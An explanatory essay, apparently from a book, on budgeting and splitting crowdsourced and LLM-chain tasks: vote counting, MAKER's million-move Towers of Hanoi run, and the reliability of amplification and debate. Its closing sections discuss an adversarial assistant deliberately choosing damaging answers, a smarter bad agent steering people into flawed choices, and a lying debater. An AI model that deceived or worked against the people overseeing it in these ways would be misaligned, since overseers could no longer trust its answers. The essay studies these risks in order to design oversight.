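Tran-Thanh and colleagues planted one mistake in each of 97 sentences from children's stories, computer science textbooks and research papers. Mechanical Turk workers were paid the prices used above to find mistakes, fix them and check the fixes. *Soylent*'s method, with ten finders, five fixes per place and five checks per fix, corrected 86 sentences at an average cost of $1.40 per sentence.

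The team ran BudgetFix with 163 combinations of settings. In 124 of them, its accuracy was statistically similar to *Soylent*'s, and it cost 32% less on average. Some of these settings corrected up to seven fewer sentences than *Soylent*, though. A fairer comparison is with the settings that corrected exactly 86 sentences, as *Soylent* did, and these cost 16% less on average. With the other 39 settings, BudgetFix was significantly less accurate because it bought too few finds or fixes.

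One of the better settings used ten finders, as *Soylent* did, and matched its accuracy for $1.08 per sentence. It paid for an average of 4.2 fixes instead of 6.1 and 3.6 checks instead of 7.6. Since the Find stage was identical, the whole saving came from passing fewer candidates to later stages.

A requester with new text wouldn't know in advance which settings would work. In a follow-up paper, *Crowdsourcing Complex Workflows under Budget Constraints* (2015), Tran-Thanh, Huynh and colleagues found that BudgetFix corrected about 85% of a new set of sentences with its best settings. When they allowed three candidate places instead of two and raised ε from 0.1 to 0.2, it corrected 73%, well below what *Soylent*'s simple rules achieved.

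### Spending more on the harder sentences

The same paper introduced Budgeteer, which divides one budget among many sentences and has no other parameter to set. It first buys three finds for each sentence. If all three workers mark the same place, it buys three fixes, and if those agree, it treats the sentence as easy and buys nothing more for it after this first phase.

Budgeteer estimates how difficult each remaining sentence is from the number of different places and corrections that workers suggest. It divides the rest of the money to minimize the sum of the sentences' error bounds, then runs tournaments like BudgetFix's on each sentence. It still uses the early answers, so the exploration costs little extra.

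To test it, the researchers collected more answers than any method needed for 100 sentences, then simulated each method 100 times on random selections from them:

| Method | Cost per sentence | Sentences corrected |
|---|---|---|
| *Soylent*'s rules | $1.38 | 84.4% |
| BudgetFix, best settings | $0.71 | 85.1% |
| Budgeteer | $0.75 | 85.3% |

Budgeteer cost 45% less than *Soylent*'s method. It cost slightly more than BudgetFix did with its best settings, but the researchers had found those settings by trying many on the same sentences. Budgeteer's main advantage is that it doesn't need this search.

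Standard readability scores would have been a poor guide to how to divide the budget. Budgeteer finished 39% of the simplest sentences in its first phase, but also 28% of the most complex ones, which came from the terms and conditions of shopping websites. A spelling mistake can be obvious even in a sentence that is hard to read.

Larger budgets helped less and less. Workers had left some of the sentences uncorrected, so no division of the money could have produced the right answer for them.

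Hotaling and Bagrow (2020), in *Efficient crowdsourcing of crowd-generated microtasks*, studied a related problem, in which workers propose new yes-or-no questions for others to answer. Even slow growth in the number of questions can use up a budget before most of them get an answer. Their method estimates how many more votes each open question needs. If a of the first n votes are "yes" and the tolerated error is δ, the estimate is

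ln(2/δ) / (2(a/n − ½)²) − n

With a tolerated error of 5%, a question with eight "yes" votes out of ten needs about 11 more votes, while one with six out of ten needs about 175 more. The requester should ask for a new question when its expected cost is lower than the cost of finishing the cheapest open one. This rule improved accuracy in experiments, but it suits collections in which some questions can stay unanswered. It doesn't suit adding up an expenses claim, where every receipt has to be included, even if it is hard to read.

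Money can also move between stages as the work proceeds. Hélouët, Miklos and Singh (2021), in *Cost and Quality Assurance in Crowdsourcing Workflows*, give the example of a survey of pollinating insects. Workers discard blurred photographs, others classify the rest, and an expert takes the difficult ones. The researchers modeled such workflows as stages of yes-or-no questions and compared three ways of hiring:

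- **Static:** every microtask gets the same number of workers.
- **Synchronous:** each stage keeps hiring for uncertain items until all of them are reliable enough, and only then does the next stage begin.
- **Asynchronous:** each item moves on as soon as its own answer is reliable enough.

Both flexible methods saved money in every case tested. *Cost and Quality in Crowdsourcing Workflows* (2021), by the same researchers, reports better accuracy too. Surprisingly, the synchronous method was generally more efficient than the asynchronous one. Perhaps a requester who waits for a whole stage to finish knows better how much money the next stage will need. However, the slowest item can then hold up all the others.

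### Checking every item against every category

Text correction has a small fan-out compared with building a taxonomy, a tree of categories for a collection of items. In *Cascade* (2013), Chilton, Little and colleagues had crowd workers build taxonomies for collections such as 100 travel tips. Some workers suggested a category for each item, and others voted for the best suggestions. Five workers then judged whether each item belonged in each surviving category, and a program built the tree from their answers.

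For a collection of 64 items, one round of this process takes about 1,760 microtasks. Suggesting categories takes 20 of them, and the first comparison of 32 items with all the categories takes 1,100, even though each microtask covers seven categories.

By Chilton and colleagues' measures, the crowd's taxonomies were 80–90% as good as those of professional information architects. But the crowd spent more than 40 hours on three collections, compared with six to seven for the average expert. They attribute most of the extra time to having five people do every task.

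The crowd's work cost $1.61 per item for a collection of 22 items, $1.63 for 67 and $2.24 for 100, an increase that repetition alone doesn't explain. Over the same collections, the experts' cost per item fell from $1.59 to $0.71. An expert who has learned the categories can reuse that knowledge for the next item, while Cascade needs a new set of paid comparisons. The number of comparisons is items times categories, so doubling both quadruples it.

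Bragg, Mausam and Weld (2013), in *Crowdsourcing Multi-Label Classification for Taxonomy Creation*, reduced the number of votes needed at this stage with a system called Deluge. They tested it on 100 items and 33 categories, where collecting five votes on every item-category pair took 165 votes per item. Cascade required four "yes" votes out of five, so two "no" votes were enough to reject a category. Stopping as soon as the result was certain reduced the total to 72 votes per item without changing any answers.

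Lowering the vote threshold helped accuracy. Workers recognized only 76% of the categories that fit an item but rejected 98% of those that didn't. If their votes were independent, requiring four votes out of five would keep 65% of the right categories, and requiring three would keep 91%. Bragg and colleagues used the lower threshold and stopped whenever the first two votes agreed. This took 69 votes per item, and the F-score, which penalizes both missed and wrongly added categories, rose from 0.75 to 0.83.

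Their most labor-efficient method also used relationships between categories learned from earlier items. For example, if workers say that an item is a person, it is more likely to be an actor and less likely to be a place. The method always asked the question whose answer was expected to be most informative. It reached an F-score of about 0.76 after 16 votes per item, with less than a tenth of the labor Cascade needed for similar accuracy.

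That figure leaves out the cost of learning how the categories were related. For each test item, the researchers trained the model on the other 99 items, using five votes for every category of each item. If a requester labeled the first 100 of 1,000 items in full and the rest with 16 votes each, the saving would be about 81% instead of 90%. A requester with only 100 items might save little.

### A constant factor or slower growth?

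Most of these methods reduce the cost by a constant factor. Weld (2015), in *Planning to Control Crowd-Sourced Workflows*, estimated that organizing crowd work automatically saves 30–85% of the labor, and the results above mostly fall within or near that range. Probabilistic planning is another way to decide when to stop, buying another answer only when its expected benefit exceeds its price.

Karger, Oh and Shah (2011) proved in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems* that bringing the error on a single question below ε can take at least (C/q) × log(2/ε) answers, where C is a constant and q reflects the quality of the crowd. This limit applies to the least favorable mix of workers and assumes that the requester can't identify good workers and rehire them. Under those conditions, even a method that uses earlier answers to decide what to buy next can improve only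 the constant.

Filtering can save more, because unfiltered candidates multiply at every stage. If each answer leads to five microtasks in the next stage, five successive stages contain 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,905 microtasks. Passing on only the best answer each time reduces the total to 25. But a simple rule such as *Soylent*'s threshold already prevents much of this growth, so BudgetFix and Budgeteer could save at most about half of what remained.

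Deluge might also slow the growth in the number of questions as categories are added. If every answer ruled out half of the remaining categories, finding the right one among 1,000 would take about ten questions instead of 1,000, not counting repeats. Bragg and colleagues tested only one number of categories, so we can't tell from their experiment whether real collections come close to this.

Even a constant-factor saving can make a workflow much more reliable. In the three-stage example, if every answer cost 45% less, the same $3.98 would reduce the total error from 5% to about 0.2%, provided that the workers' mistakes were independent. The saving helps much less when a workflow has to grow. Filtering can't remove microtasks that the final answer needs, such as the fixes for 50 genuine mistakes, and a 45% saving would not pay for twice as many of them.

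## Deciding how finely to divide the task

So far the steps have been fixed, and the requester has chosen only how many people to pay for each. The requester can also choose how large each step is. One worker could read all nineteen receipts and add them up. Nineteen workers could read one each while a twentieth adds the totals. The requester could also split each reading further, having one person mark the printed total and another type it.

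Smaller steps are usually easier to do, check and repeat. But dividing a task into more steps leaves each one a smaller error allowance, and the requester pays more often for workers to read instructions and take over from one another. Each worker also sees less of the task. Someone who sees the whole pile of receipts may notice that two are for the same dinner, but someone who sees only one receipt can't.

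### Small steps done by one person

In *Break It Down*, Cheng, Teevan and colleagues (2015) had 110 crowd workers each do one of three kinds of task, both whole and in pieces. Some added up a ten-item receipt, all at once or by adding one item at a time to a running total. Others sorted seven lines of numbers, or compared the lines in pairs while software did the sorting. The rest typed out 30 seconds of speech, as a single clip or as five short ones.

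People made fewer mistakes in all three tasks when the work was divided into pieces. Using a statistical model, Cheng and colleagues estimate that people got about 10% of receipt totals wrong when they did the task whole and 5% when they did it in pieces. The estimate for receipts alone is imprecise, but the improvement across the three tasks is clear. They suggest that typing each running total left people with less to work out in their heads.

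Divided tasks generally took longer than whole ones. Dividing a receipt added 42 seconds according to the paper's text, or 19 according to its statistical model, to the roughly 55 seconds the undivided task took. Splitting the speech added little time, perhaps because people typing the whole clip already paused it as they went. When the researchers interrupted people with simple arithmetic problems, whole receipts took longer but divided ones hardly did, which is useful for workers who fit microtasks into spare moments.

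In this experiment, the same person did every piece, so nobody had to understand a stranger's notes. After ten additions, the worker had seen the entire receipt. The result supports small steps, but it doesn't show that a requester can give each step to a different person without losing something.

### Who decides where to split

A pile of receipts is easy to divide because each receipt is a separate item. For less obvious cases, Kulkarni, Can and Hartmann (2012) let the crowd decide how to divide the work. In their system, *Turkomatic*, a worker who received a job could either do it or break it into smaller jobs for others, and workers voted on the submissions. Without supervision, this worked for only some jobs, and extra votes did not fix bad divisions. Results improved substantially when the requester corrected the plan.

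One likely reason is that voters judge a division before anyone has carried it out, when a missing piece is easy to overlook. The result can then be wrong even if every later step is done correctly. If the plan for an expenses claim leaves out converting foreign currency, more votes on each amount won't fix the omission.

Even a good plan can turn out to be wrong once work begins. For example, a worker may notice that a receipt is in yen but have only a box for a number. Retelny, Bernstein and Valentine (2017) argue in *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough* that complex work needs people to change the plan as they go, and that fixed workflows stop them. According to 1Cademy's notes on the subject, *Workflows Prevent Workers from Pivoting*, workers could not act on a better approach even when they had found one, and they focused more on their own part than on the final product because each step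 was designed for one person to finish alone.

People in teams with roles instead of fixed steps could talk to each other and change course. But 1Cademy's *Workflows Encode the Best Practices* notes that their plans were inconsistent, so they worked in a poor order and missed steps that a workflow would have included.

An experiment by Stanford's Human-Computer Interaction Group favored fixed plans. The group hired 22 experts in design, user research and web development and put them in six teams, some with a prepared workflow and some managing themselves. The teams with a workflow needed an average of 13 hours of work and the others almost 24. Every team with a workflow used fewer hours than any team without one. If there were three teams of each kind, chance alone would produce this separation one time in 20. The hours also measure only effort, and the researchers could prepare a suitable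 plan for this task in advance, while Retelny and colleagues' objection is mainly about goals for which nobody can do so.

### Why voting favors short steps

Designers of AI systems face the same choice when they chain together calls to a language model. *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* reviewed 107 papers and found that crowd workflows and chains of model calls share many techniques, including redundancy. The strongest argument for very small steps comes from work on these chains. Meyerson and colleagues built their million-move system, MAKER, so that each model call chose a single move, and they calculated what larger steps would cost.

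Suppose a task has s moves, and each answer covers m of them. Each move is right with probability p and costs c. Two answers count as the same vote only if they match on all m moves.

An answer is completely right with probability p^m. Wrong answers can differ in many ways, but suppose that only one of them ever comes up repeatedly, an answer with a mistake at one particular move. Its probability is (1 − p) × p^(m − 1). The share of answers that are one or the other is

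p^m + (1 − p) × p^(m − 1) = p^(m − 1)

Only these answers help to settle the vote, so the requester has to buy 1/p^(m − 1) answers on average for each useful one. Among the useful answers, a share p is right, just as with single moves. The lead-by-k rule therefore still needs about k/(2p − 1) useful votes for each group of moves. There are s/m groups, and each answer costs c × m, so the total cost is about

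c × s × k / ((2p − 1) × p^(m − 1))

The group size cancels out except in the last term, which multiplies the cost by p^−(m − 1). With moves that are right 99% of the time, the results are:

| Moves per answer (m) | Answers that help settle the vote | Cost multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 100 | 37% | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | about 22,900 |

With larger groups, fewer votes have to be right, so the required lead falls slightly. For a million moves and a 95% chance of success, it drops from four to three, which cuts the cost by a quarter but barely changes the last row.

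The effect is small for short tasks. If people get 10% of ten-item receipts wrong, as in Cheng and colleagues' experiment, the factor is only 1.1. Splitting a receipt just to make the votes match would add more time than it saved.

The formula also omits the cost of starting a new answer, even though every worker has to read the instructions and every call to a model has to include them. If this overhead costs as much as one move, the cheapest size at 99% accuracy is nine or ten moves per answer, which costs about 40% less than one move at a time. At 99.9% accuracy, the cheapest size is about 31 moves.

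Much of the steep rise comes from requiring whole answers to match. Voting on each part separately, as with the words of a transcription, is harder in a chain of moves because each move after a mistake starts from the wrong position. But the moves before the mistake are still correct, and a better voting rule could use them.

### A million moves without a mistake

In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

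Meyerson and colleagues first tested several models on a sample of moves. The error rate per move stayed roughly constant as they added disks, and small models did about as well as more advanced ones that reason before answering. They chose GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without such reasoning, because they expected it to have the lowest total cost among the commercial models. This choice saved thousands of dollars.

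For every move, the model received the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It returned the next move and the new position. The program collected votes until one answer led by three. If mistakes are independent, a lead of three gives a 95% chance of a perfect run as long as fewer than about one in 270 answers are wrong.

Before counting answers, the program also rejected as suspicious any that were longer than 750 tokens (words or parts of words) or in the wrong format, including positions in which one of the 20 disks was missing or appeared twice. Longer answers were more likely to be wrong. The error rate was roughly one in 1,000 for short answers and about one in ten for those past about 700 tokens. In one of the longest, the model overlooked that disk 1 was on top of disk 2. It found three legal moves when there should have been only one, and repeated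 the same reasoning until it ran out of space.

The system solved the whole puzzle without an error. It needed at least 3.1 million answers, and nearly all the cost came from the first three votes on each move, because few moves were still undecided after that.

The exceptions were moves on which the model repeated its mistakes. The worst of them, move 10,241, took 18 rounds. Disk 2 was on top of one peg and disk 13 was alone on another, so the right move was to put disk 2 on disk 13. In the wrong answers, the model read the first peg's list of disks from the wrong end, mistook the bottom disk, number 14, for the top one, and moved disk 13 onto it. These answers agreed on the move but gave two different versions of the resulting position, which split their votes. The right answer kept gaining in further samples taken after the decision, so the result was probably not luck.

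In an earlier test, the team ran the model twice on the same 10,000 moves, and it got no move wrong both times. Moves that the model repeatedly got wrong were too rare to appear in that sample, but a few among a million would have spoiled the run if the model had given the wrong answer more often than the right one.

### What made the puzzle easy to divide

The strategy in the prompt left the model little to work out. If the last move did not involve disk 1, the model was to move disk 1 one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it was to make the only legal move that did not involve disk 1. Meyerson and colleagues say that they were testing whether models can carry out a plan, and that finding a good way to divide a task is a separate problem.

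Choosing the next step may be the harder part. *From Atomic to Agentic* (Kuang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models' planning on mathematics problems separately from their ability to do the work. GPT-5.2 scored 85.1 out of 100 for complete plans but only 41.0 for choosing the next step of a partly finished solution. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because another model graded the complete plans, while the next step had to resemble the one in a reference solution, so a sensible alternative could lose points. Still, every model that planned well overall did much worse at choosing the next step. MAKER's models never had to make this kind of decision.

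Each move also had exactly one right answer in a fixed format, so a program could count votes and the team could measure the error rate in advance. Even after half a million moves, the next call needed only the position of the disks and the previous move. In the bomb-plot mystery, by contrast, some reports made sense only alongside another report.

A program that checked the rules could have rejected both wrong answers at move 10,241, since each put disk 13 on disk 2. A short program can even solve the whole puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues accept this and treat the puzzle as a test of scale. The test is good evidence that voting on each tiny step can keep a very long chain reliable when the steps are this simple and no information is lost between them.

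### How models do without splitting

The alternative to dividing the task is to ask one model for the whole solution. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine kinds of puzzle, such as Towers of Hanoi, in increasing sizes. The models did well on small puzzles, but past some size their accuracy fell sharply, often by more than 50%. Longer reasoning did not reliably help.

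In Towers of Hanoi, each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so the share of puzzles a model solves can drop suddenly even if its reasoning hasn't changed. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would solve 94% of six-disk puzzles, 36% of ten-disk ones and 2% of twelve-disk ones. Utsho and colleagues see the sudden drop as a sign that the models don't really follow an algorithm, because they would expect a model that did to get worse gradually, but in this puzzle such a model could also get worse suddenly.

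*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports this explanation. Models had to write out the first moves of a ten-disk puzzle with shuffled labels, so that they could not recite a memorized solution. Accuracy again collapsed as the number of moves grew, and the curve fit what would happen if small random errors accumulated. Repetition is good at removing such errors, but when a model writes one long answer, a program can vote only on the finished answer, not on each step.

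Newer models can probably handle larger puzzles before they fail, and a model that can run code may not need to write out the moves at all. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) cites a report that models that failed to list every move could write a program that listed them correctly.

### Steps that a model keeps getting wrong

Pushkin and Abbé also tested one-move answers on another puzzle, Checkers Jumping, and their results are the most serious criticism of MAKER's approach. Red and blue checkers start at opposite ends of a row, with one empty cell between them, and must swap places. They can only move forward, by sliding into the empty cell or jumping over one checker of the other color. With 12 checkers on each side, the solution takes just 168 moves, and the prompt again supplied the strategy.

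With 11 checkers on each side, the model o4-mini solved the puzzle 14% of the time when it gave one answer per move. Voting on each move until one answer led by three raised this to 76%. With 12 checkers on each side, the success rate fell to zero without voting and to 16% with it. o4-mini almost always got most moves right, but it got a few wrong more than half the time, usually in the same way, so more votes can't fix those moves.

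The model made simple copying mistakes, leaving out a checker or adding one when a row contained long runs of identical letters. The disks in Towers of Hanoi are numbered, which makes them easier to copy. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the checkers too, but did not test this. A requester could likewise number the receipts in a pile before asking anyone to list them.

MAKER's discarding might catch many of the errors about which a model is confident, though Pushkin and Abbé, who tested voting without it, doubt that it would. A row with a missing checker has the wrong length, and a program could reject it as easily as MAKER rejected a position with a missing disk. Discarding would still miss mistakes that leave a plausible position.

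Their remedy, a system called LEAD, makes some steps larger. It first collects several one-move answers and accepts the move if they all agree. If they don't, it collects answers that give the next eight moves, some starting from the current position and some from the one before it. The vote covers only the disputed move, so the eight-move answers don't have to match in full. An answer that starts from the earlier position counts only if its first move is the one the system already made.

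LEAD solved the puzzle every time with 11 checkers on each side, 56% of the time with 12 and 76% with 13. The extra context seems to help because starting from a different move can avoid the difficulty. On its hardest move with 15 checkers on each side, GPT-5.2 was right half the time when it started at that move, 74% when it started one move earlier and every time when it started two moves earlier. GPT-5.2 also did better on larger puzzles when it chose how many moves to make before starting afresh than when it made one at a time.

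With 11 or 12 checkers, LEAD needed about four times as much text as voting on single moves to achieve this improvement. When GPT-5.2 cast 17 first votes, they often all agreed on a wrong move, so LEAD didn't look further ahead. Raising the number of first votes to 70 solved most of that problem and brought success to 80%, but LEAD then used 21 times as much text as voting.

The hard moves differed from model to model, so mixing models might be a cheaper way to reduce repeated mistakes, as it was when models from different families labeled social media posts. Pushkin and Abbé did not try mixing models.

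### Less orderly tasks

In a small first experiment on multiplication, Meyerson and colleagues had the model divide the problems itself instead of giving it a strategy. Some calls to the model split a problem into two simpler ones and proposed how to combine the results, others solved the pieces, and others voted at each stage. With enough votes, GPT-4.1 mini multiplied five-digit numbers perfectly and got 95% of six-digit problems right, better than a single call in both cases. Voting on how to divide the problem also worked better than it had in *Turkomatic*. But there are well-known ways to split up multiplication, and every piece still has one right answer.

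Scientific simulation is less orderly. *AutoMOOSE* (2026) describes a system in which separate agents prepare a physics simulation, run it, check the output and recover from failures. The system produced valid input files for all eight test tasks every time, but a valid file can still describe the wrong simulation. The paper does not claim that several agents are generally better than one. The benefit it describes comes from giving different stages their own checks and tools, and these stages are far larger than MAKER's single moves.

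Other results suggest that splitting often adds little. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (2026) examined 14 workflows designed by AFlow, a program that searches for good ways to organize calls to a model. Seven had no real division of labor and ran the same prompt three times, then combined the answers. Four of those seven did worse than simply repeating a question and taking the most common answer.

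Splitting a task can also make results worse. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) cites an experiment with PlanCraft, a planning test in which each step depends on the one before. Scores were 39% to 70% lower with several agents than with one, depending on how the agents were organized. The paper gives the example of fixing a bug by interpreting a failed test, finding the cause and writing the correction. If a different agent does each step, the third writes the correction without whatever the first left out of its message, whereas a single agent would still remember what it learned from the test.

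Towers of Hanoi is just as sequential, so the order of the steps can't explain why splitting helped there. The difference is probably in the handover. MAKER passed on a short, complete list of disks, and splitting made it possible to vote on every move. If a handover has to summarize what someone has understood, the requester can test the split on a small sample by having some workers do two neighboring steps together and others do them separately. If the workers who split the steps do worse even after voting, the steps are too small.

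## Whether amplification can stay reliable as it deepens

Amplification would split questions much further than the million-move puzzle was split, and nobody would plan the division in advance. *Factored Cognition*, from Ought, a nonprofit that studied how to divide thinking into small tasks, illustrates this with a thought experiment. You have 15 minutes to answer a question, but you can hand up to 100 parts of it to copies of yourself. They also have 15 minutes each, and they work so fast that you get their answers at once. Each copy then gets 100 assistants of its own, and so on. With three levels of assistants, 1,010,101 people would each contribute 15 minutes, or about 126 years of full-time work in total.

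Nobody could pay for that on every question, even with AI models instead of people. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, therefore alternate between delegation and training:

1. Train a model to answer small questions as a person would.
2. Give a person a harder question. The person splits it, asks copies of the model the parts, and combines their answers.
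3. Train a new model to give the group's answer directly.
4. Go back to step 2, with the new model as the assistant.

Beth Barnes, who has worked on such methods, explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that a model trained on the group's answers imitates a tree of questions, and that each repetition makes the tree deeper. If every question splits into ten, the model imitates a tree of 11 answers after one round, 111 after two and 1,111 after three, although each round uses only groups of eleven.

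Amplification is attractive for supervising AI because people only divide questions and combine answers, so they never have to judge a whole answer that is beyond them. If the process works, OpenAI expects the final model to handle tasks made up of very many parts without human help, even though nobody could train a model on those tasks directly at the outset.

### How errors grow with depth

In a tree where every answer must be right, each extra level multiplies the expected number of errors by about ten. If each answer is wrong 0.1% of the time, independently of the others, three levels below the top question are enough to make an error more likely than not:

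| Levels below the top | Answers | Chance of at least one error | The same, with three votes per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.0003% |
| 1 | 11 | 1.1% | 0.003% |
| 2 | 111 | 10.5% | 0.03% |
| 3 | 1,111 | 67% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 11,111 | practically certain | 3.3% |

A model that perfectly imitates the group inherits the group's errors, so its error rate rises in the same way from round to round. Training can lower or raise that rate. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) note in *AI safety via debate* that supervised learning can remove unsystematic errors from its training data, so a model may learn the usual right answer and ignore a rare slip. But the model will also learn the group's consistent mistakes and add some of its own.

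For ordinary mistakes, the table is often too pessimistic, because a parent question may not need every sub-answer. Paul Christiano, who proposed amplification, worried about a worse case, in which an assistant works against the person it is supposed to help. Such an assistant could choose the most damaging answer, so the parent question might be answered wrongly even if it could tolerate a random mistake.

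### Sharing sub-answers or working them out again

The last column of the table assumes that three answerers vote on each question and pass on one result, which everyone above them shares. For three levels, that takes 3 × 1,111 = 3,333 answers. If each voter instead gets separate sub-answers, each level needs 30 times as many answers as the one above it, for a total of 3 + 90 + 2,700 + 81,000 = 83,793 answers.

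Spending the extra money on separate subtrees lowers the top answer's error rate to about 0.0003%, because an error lower down misleads only one of the three voters. But sharing subtrees and collecting seven votes per answer is cheaper and more reliable. It takes 7,777 answers and lowers the error rate to about 0.000004%.

Sharing sub-answers among voters is safe if two conditions hold. First, each sub-answer must be reliable enough before anyone uses it, because a wrong one misleads all the voters above it and they can't outvote it. Second, the voters must need the same sub-answers, so they must agree on how to divide the question. If that division is bad, extra votes can't repair it, as in *Turkomatic*.

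A compromise is to have three people divide the top question separately and to share answers at every level below. This would take 9,993 answers, about three times as many as the plan that needs the fewest, and would guard against one bad division at the top, where it does the most harm.

Training makes sharing matter much less for the running cost, because calling a model that stands in for 111 answers costs about as much as calling one that stands in for a single answer. A group of eleven answers with three votes each therefore takes 33 calls with sharing and 93 without, however deep the tree it represents. The expense moves to training a new model in every round.

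### Regaining reliability after each round

In 2016, Christiano proposed following each round of delegation with a step that restores reliability, which he called *reliability amplification*. For example, three agents might each have a small chance ε of being bad. They discuss a decision, and each proposes an action. Each agent then approves the proposals it finds acceptable, and the group picks at random among those with the most approvals.

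If ε is 1%, two or more of the three agents are bad only 0.03% of the time, and little can be done about those cases. Exactly one is bad 2.9% of the time. If the group chose at random in those cases, the bad proposal would win a third of them, and the group would be no more reliable than a single agent. The improvement therefore depends on whether the two good agents can recognize a good proposal. If they always do, the error falls from ε to about 3ε², or 0.03%, but if the bad proposal still wins one time in ten, it falls only to about 0.3%.

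Good agents don't have to be very good at this. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) proves that repeated comparisons can magnify even a slight ability to tell sound steps from unsound ones. With r comparisons and an edge of σ over chance, the error falls as

e^(−2rσ²)

A judge who picks the better of two options 60% of the time has an edge of 0.1 and would need about 350 comparisons to bring this expression down to 0.1%. One who is right 80% of the time would need about 40. But the theorem requires an edge at every step, and someone must already have proposed a sound option.

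Squaring the error rather than dividing it makes a large difference over many rounds. Suppose that each round forms groups of eleven, in which any bad answer makes the group's result wrong, and then takes the majority answer of three such groups. An agent that starts with a 0.1% error rate improves to 0.036% after one round and 0.005% after two. One that starts at 0.5% gets worse, reaching 0.8% and then 2.2%. Voting removes errors faster than delegation adds them only when the error rate is below about 0.29%.

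Discussion also takes effort that the agents could have spent on the question, so the reliability step makes them less capable. Christiano argued that squaring the error would still be enough if the starting error is small. A fixed number of delegation rounds makes up for the lost capability but multiplies the error by a fixed factor, and squaring a small enough error reduces it by more than those rounds increase it.

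He thought that a constant-factor gain was the more likely result, because good agents won't always recognize each other's proposals. In that case a small starting error is no longer enough. Let each delegation step add Δ′ to capability and multiply the error by R′, and let each reliability step take away Δ and divide the error by R. Progress is possible if

Δ′/log(R′) > Δ/log(R)

Delegation must add more capability for each unit of reliability it loses than the reliability step gives up to restore that unit. If delegation multiplies errors by 11 and each reliability step divides them by 3, offsetting one delegation step takes about 2.2 reliability steps. If each reliability step removes a fifth of the capability that delegation added, more than half of the gain is left. If each removes half, the agents end up slightly less capable than when they started.

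Christiano considered the condition plausible but far from certain. Capability has no agreed unit, so it's hard to see how anyone could check the inequality before trying the method. Even if the inequality holds, errors in human judgments and in training limit how reliable the agents can become.

### Why agents are harder to combine than circuits

In a computer, three copies of a circuit should produce the same output, so a majority vote can correct an error in one of them. But an open question may have many acceptable answers. In Christiano's example, each agent picks at random from 99 good answers and one bad one. If the agents with good answers have no way of agreeing on one, voting can't separate the bad answer from the rest, and the error rate stays at 1% however many agents take part. Requesters had the same difficulty with sentences that workers rewrote.

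Longer tasks make this harder. If three researchers each propose a first experiment, each may have different follow-up experiments in mind. Choosing one proposal commits the group to its author's plan. If that author later turns out to be the bad agent, the other two can't take over, because they never knew what the experiment was for. The agents would need to write a joint plan that any of them could continue. Christiano thought that a plan shared by each pair might also be enough, if the third agent could settle disputes.

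The method also needs agents of similar ability. If two ordinary people deliberate with a far more intelligent agent that wants them to fail, they may reject its proposal and still lose, because it can steer them toward whichever of their own two proposals has a flaw they can't see. If each agent has probability ε of being bad, the chance that at least one of the three is bad is about 3ε, so the group would fail more often than a single agent working alone. Agents as capable as the bad one could notice the flaw and prefer the better proposal.

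Finally, redundancy in a circuit requires more parts but doesn't change what each part does, while agents have to read and criticize each other's proposals. If agents have 15 minutes each and spend five on discussion, they lose a third of their thinking time. Christiano did not know whether the group could make up for that.

### Questions that nearly always go wrong

One objection to the scheme is that it assumes failures are random. The agent may instead get some questions wrong nearly every time, and voting then makes a wrong answer more likely, as with the badly printed 7 that most workers read as a 1.

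An average error rate of 0.1% could mean that an agent fails at random once in 1,000 attempts at every question, or that it always fails on one question in 1,000. In the first case, taking three votes per answer cuts the chance of an error in the tree of 1,111 answers from 67% to 0.3%. In the second case, the chance stays at 67% even with a thousand votes per answer, assuming the hard questions are scattered at random through the tree. Real models are somewhere in between, as o4-mini was in the checkers puzzle.

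Christiano replied that reliability amplification addresses only the random part. He defined a good agent as one that behaves acceptably on every input, and ε as the chance of getting a bad agent. He treated inputs that make a normally good agent fail as a separate problem for *security amplification*, which aims to make such inputs harder to find.

Christiano's main idea for that problem was to let each agent see only a small piece of the input. Suppose an agent fails whenever it reads a certain phrase. If one agent reads each word and others work only with descriptions of the sentence, an attacker can't just type the phrase but has to get the agents to produce it. He later concluded that this method could not work on its own, though he still considered the general approach plausible.

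The reply doesn't explain where random failures would come from if a good agent never fails on any input. Training is one possible source, since two training runs can produce different models. But then all copies of one model are good or bad together, so three votes from the same model are worth no more than one. Christiano agreed that combining identical agents would not help. To get independent votes, a developer might have to train several models separately in each round, which would multiply the cost of the most expensive part of the process.

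### Debating one path instead of answering everything

Another way to limit errors is to avoid checking most of the tree. In the debate that Irving and colleagues propose, two AI agents answer a question and then take turns criticizing each other's statements until a person can judge the remaining point of disagreement. For example, one agent, Alice, might recommend Alaska for a vacation, and the other, Bob, might recommend Bali. Alice objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They discuss other considerations, such as the beaches, only if the decision depends on them.

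A numerical example shows how much work this can save. Alice claims that there are 78,500 prime numbers below one million, when there are 78,498. She must also say how many are below 500,000. If she gives the true number, 41,538, her total implies two primes too many in the upper half, so Bob chooses that half. If she lies about the lower half, he chooses that one. After 20 such halvings, they disagree about a single number. The judge does some arithmetic and tests whether that number is prime, instead of testing a million numbers.

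In the tree of 1,111 answers, a path from top to bottom has four questions. A developer can afford a careful judgment at the end of one path, and Irving and colleagues suggest a majority vote among several judges if one is not good enough. Amplification would need votes throughout the tree, at least while generating its training data.

Debate relies on a different assumption, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. In a small test, Irving and colleagues had two programs argue about which handwritten digit was in an image, revealing six pixels between them to a third program, the judge. With six random pixels, the judge was right 59.4% of the time. After a debate between an honest program and a lying one, it was right 88.9% of the time if the liar had to commit to a false digit at the start, and 74.4% if the liar could change its answer. The honest program had an advantage, but it already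 had the correct answer and only had to pick good pixels, whereas in a long argument it also has to find the lie.

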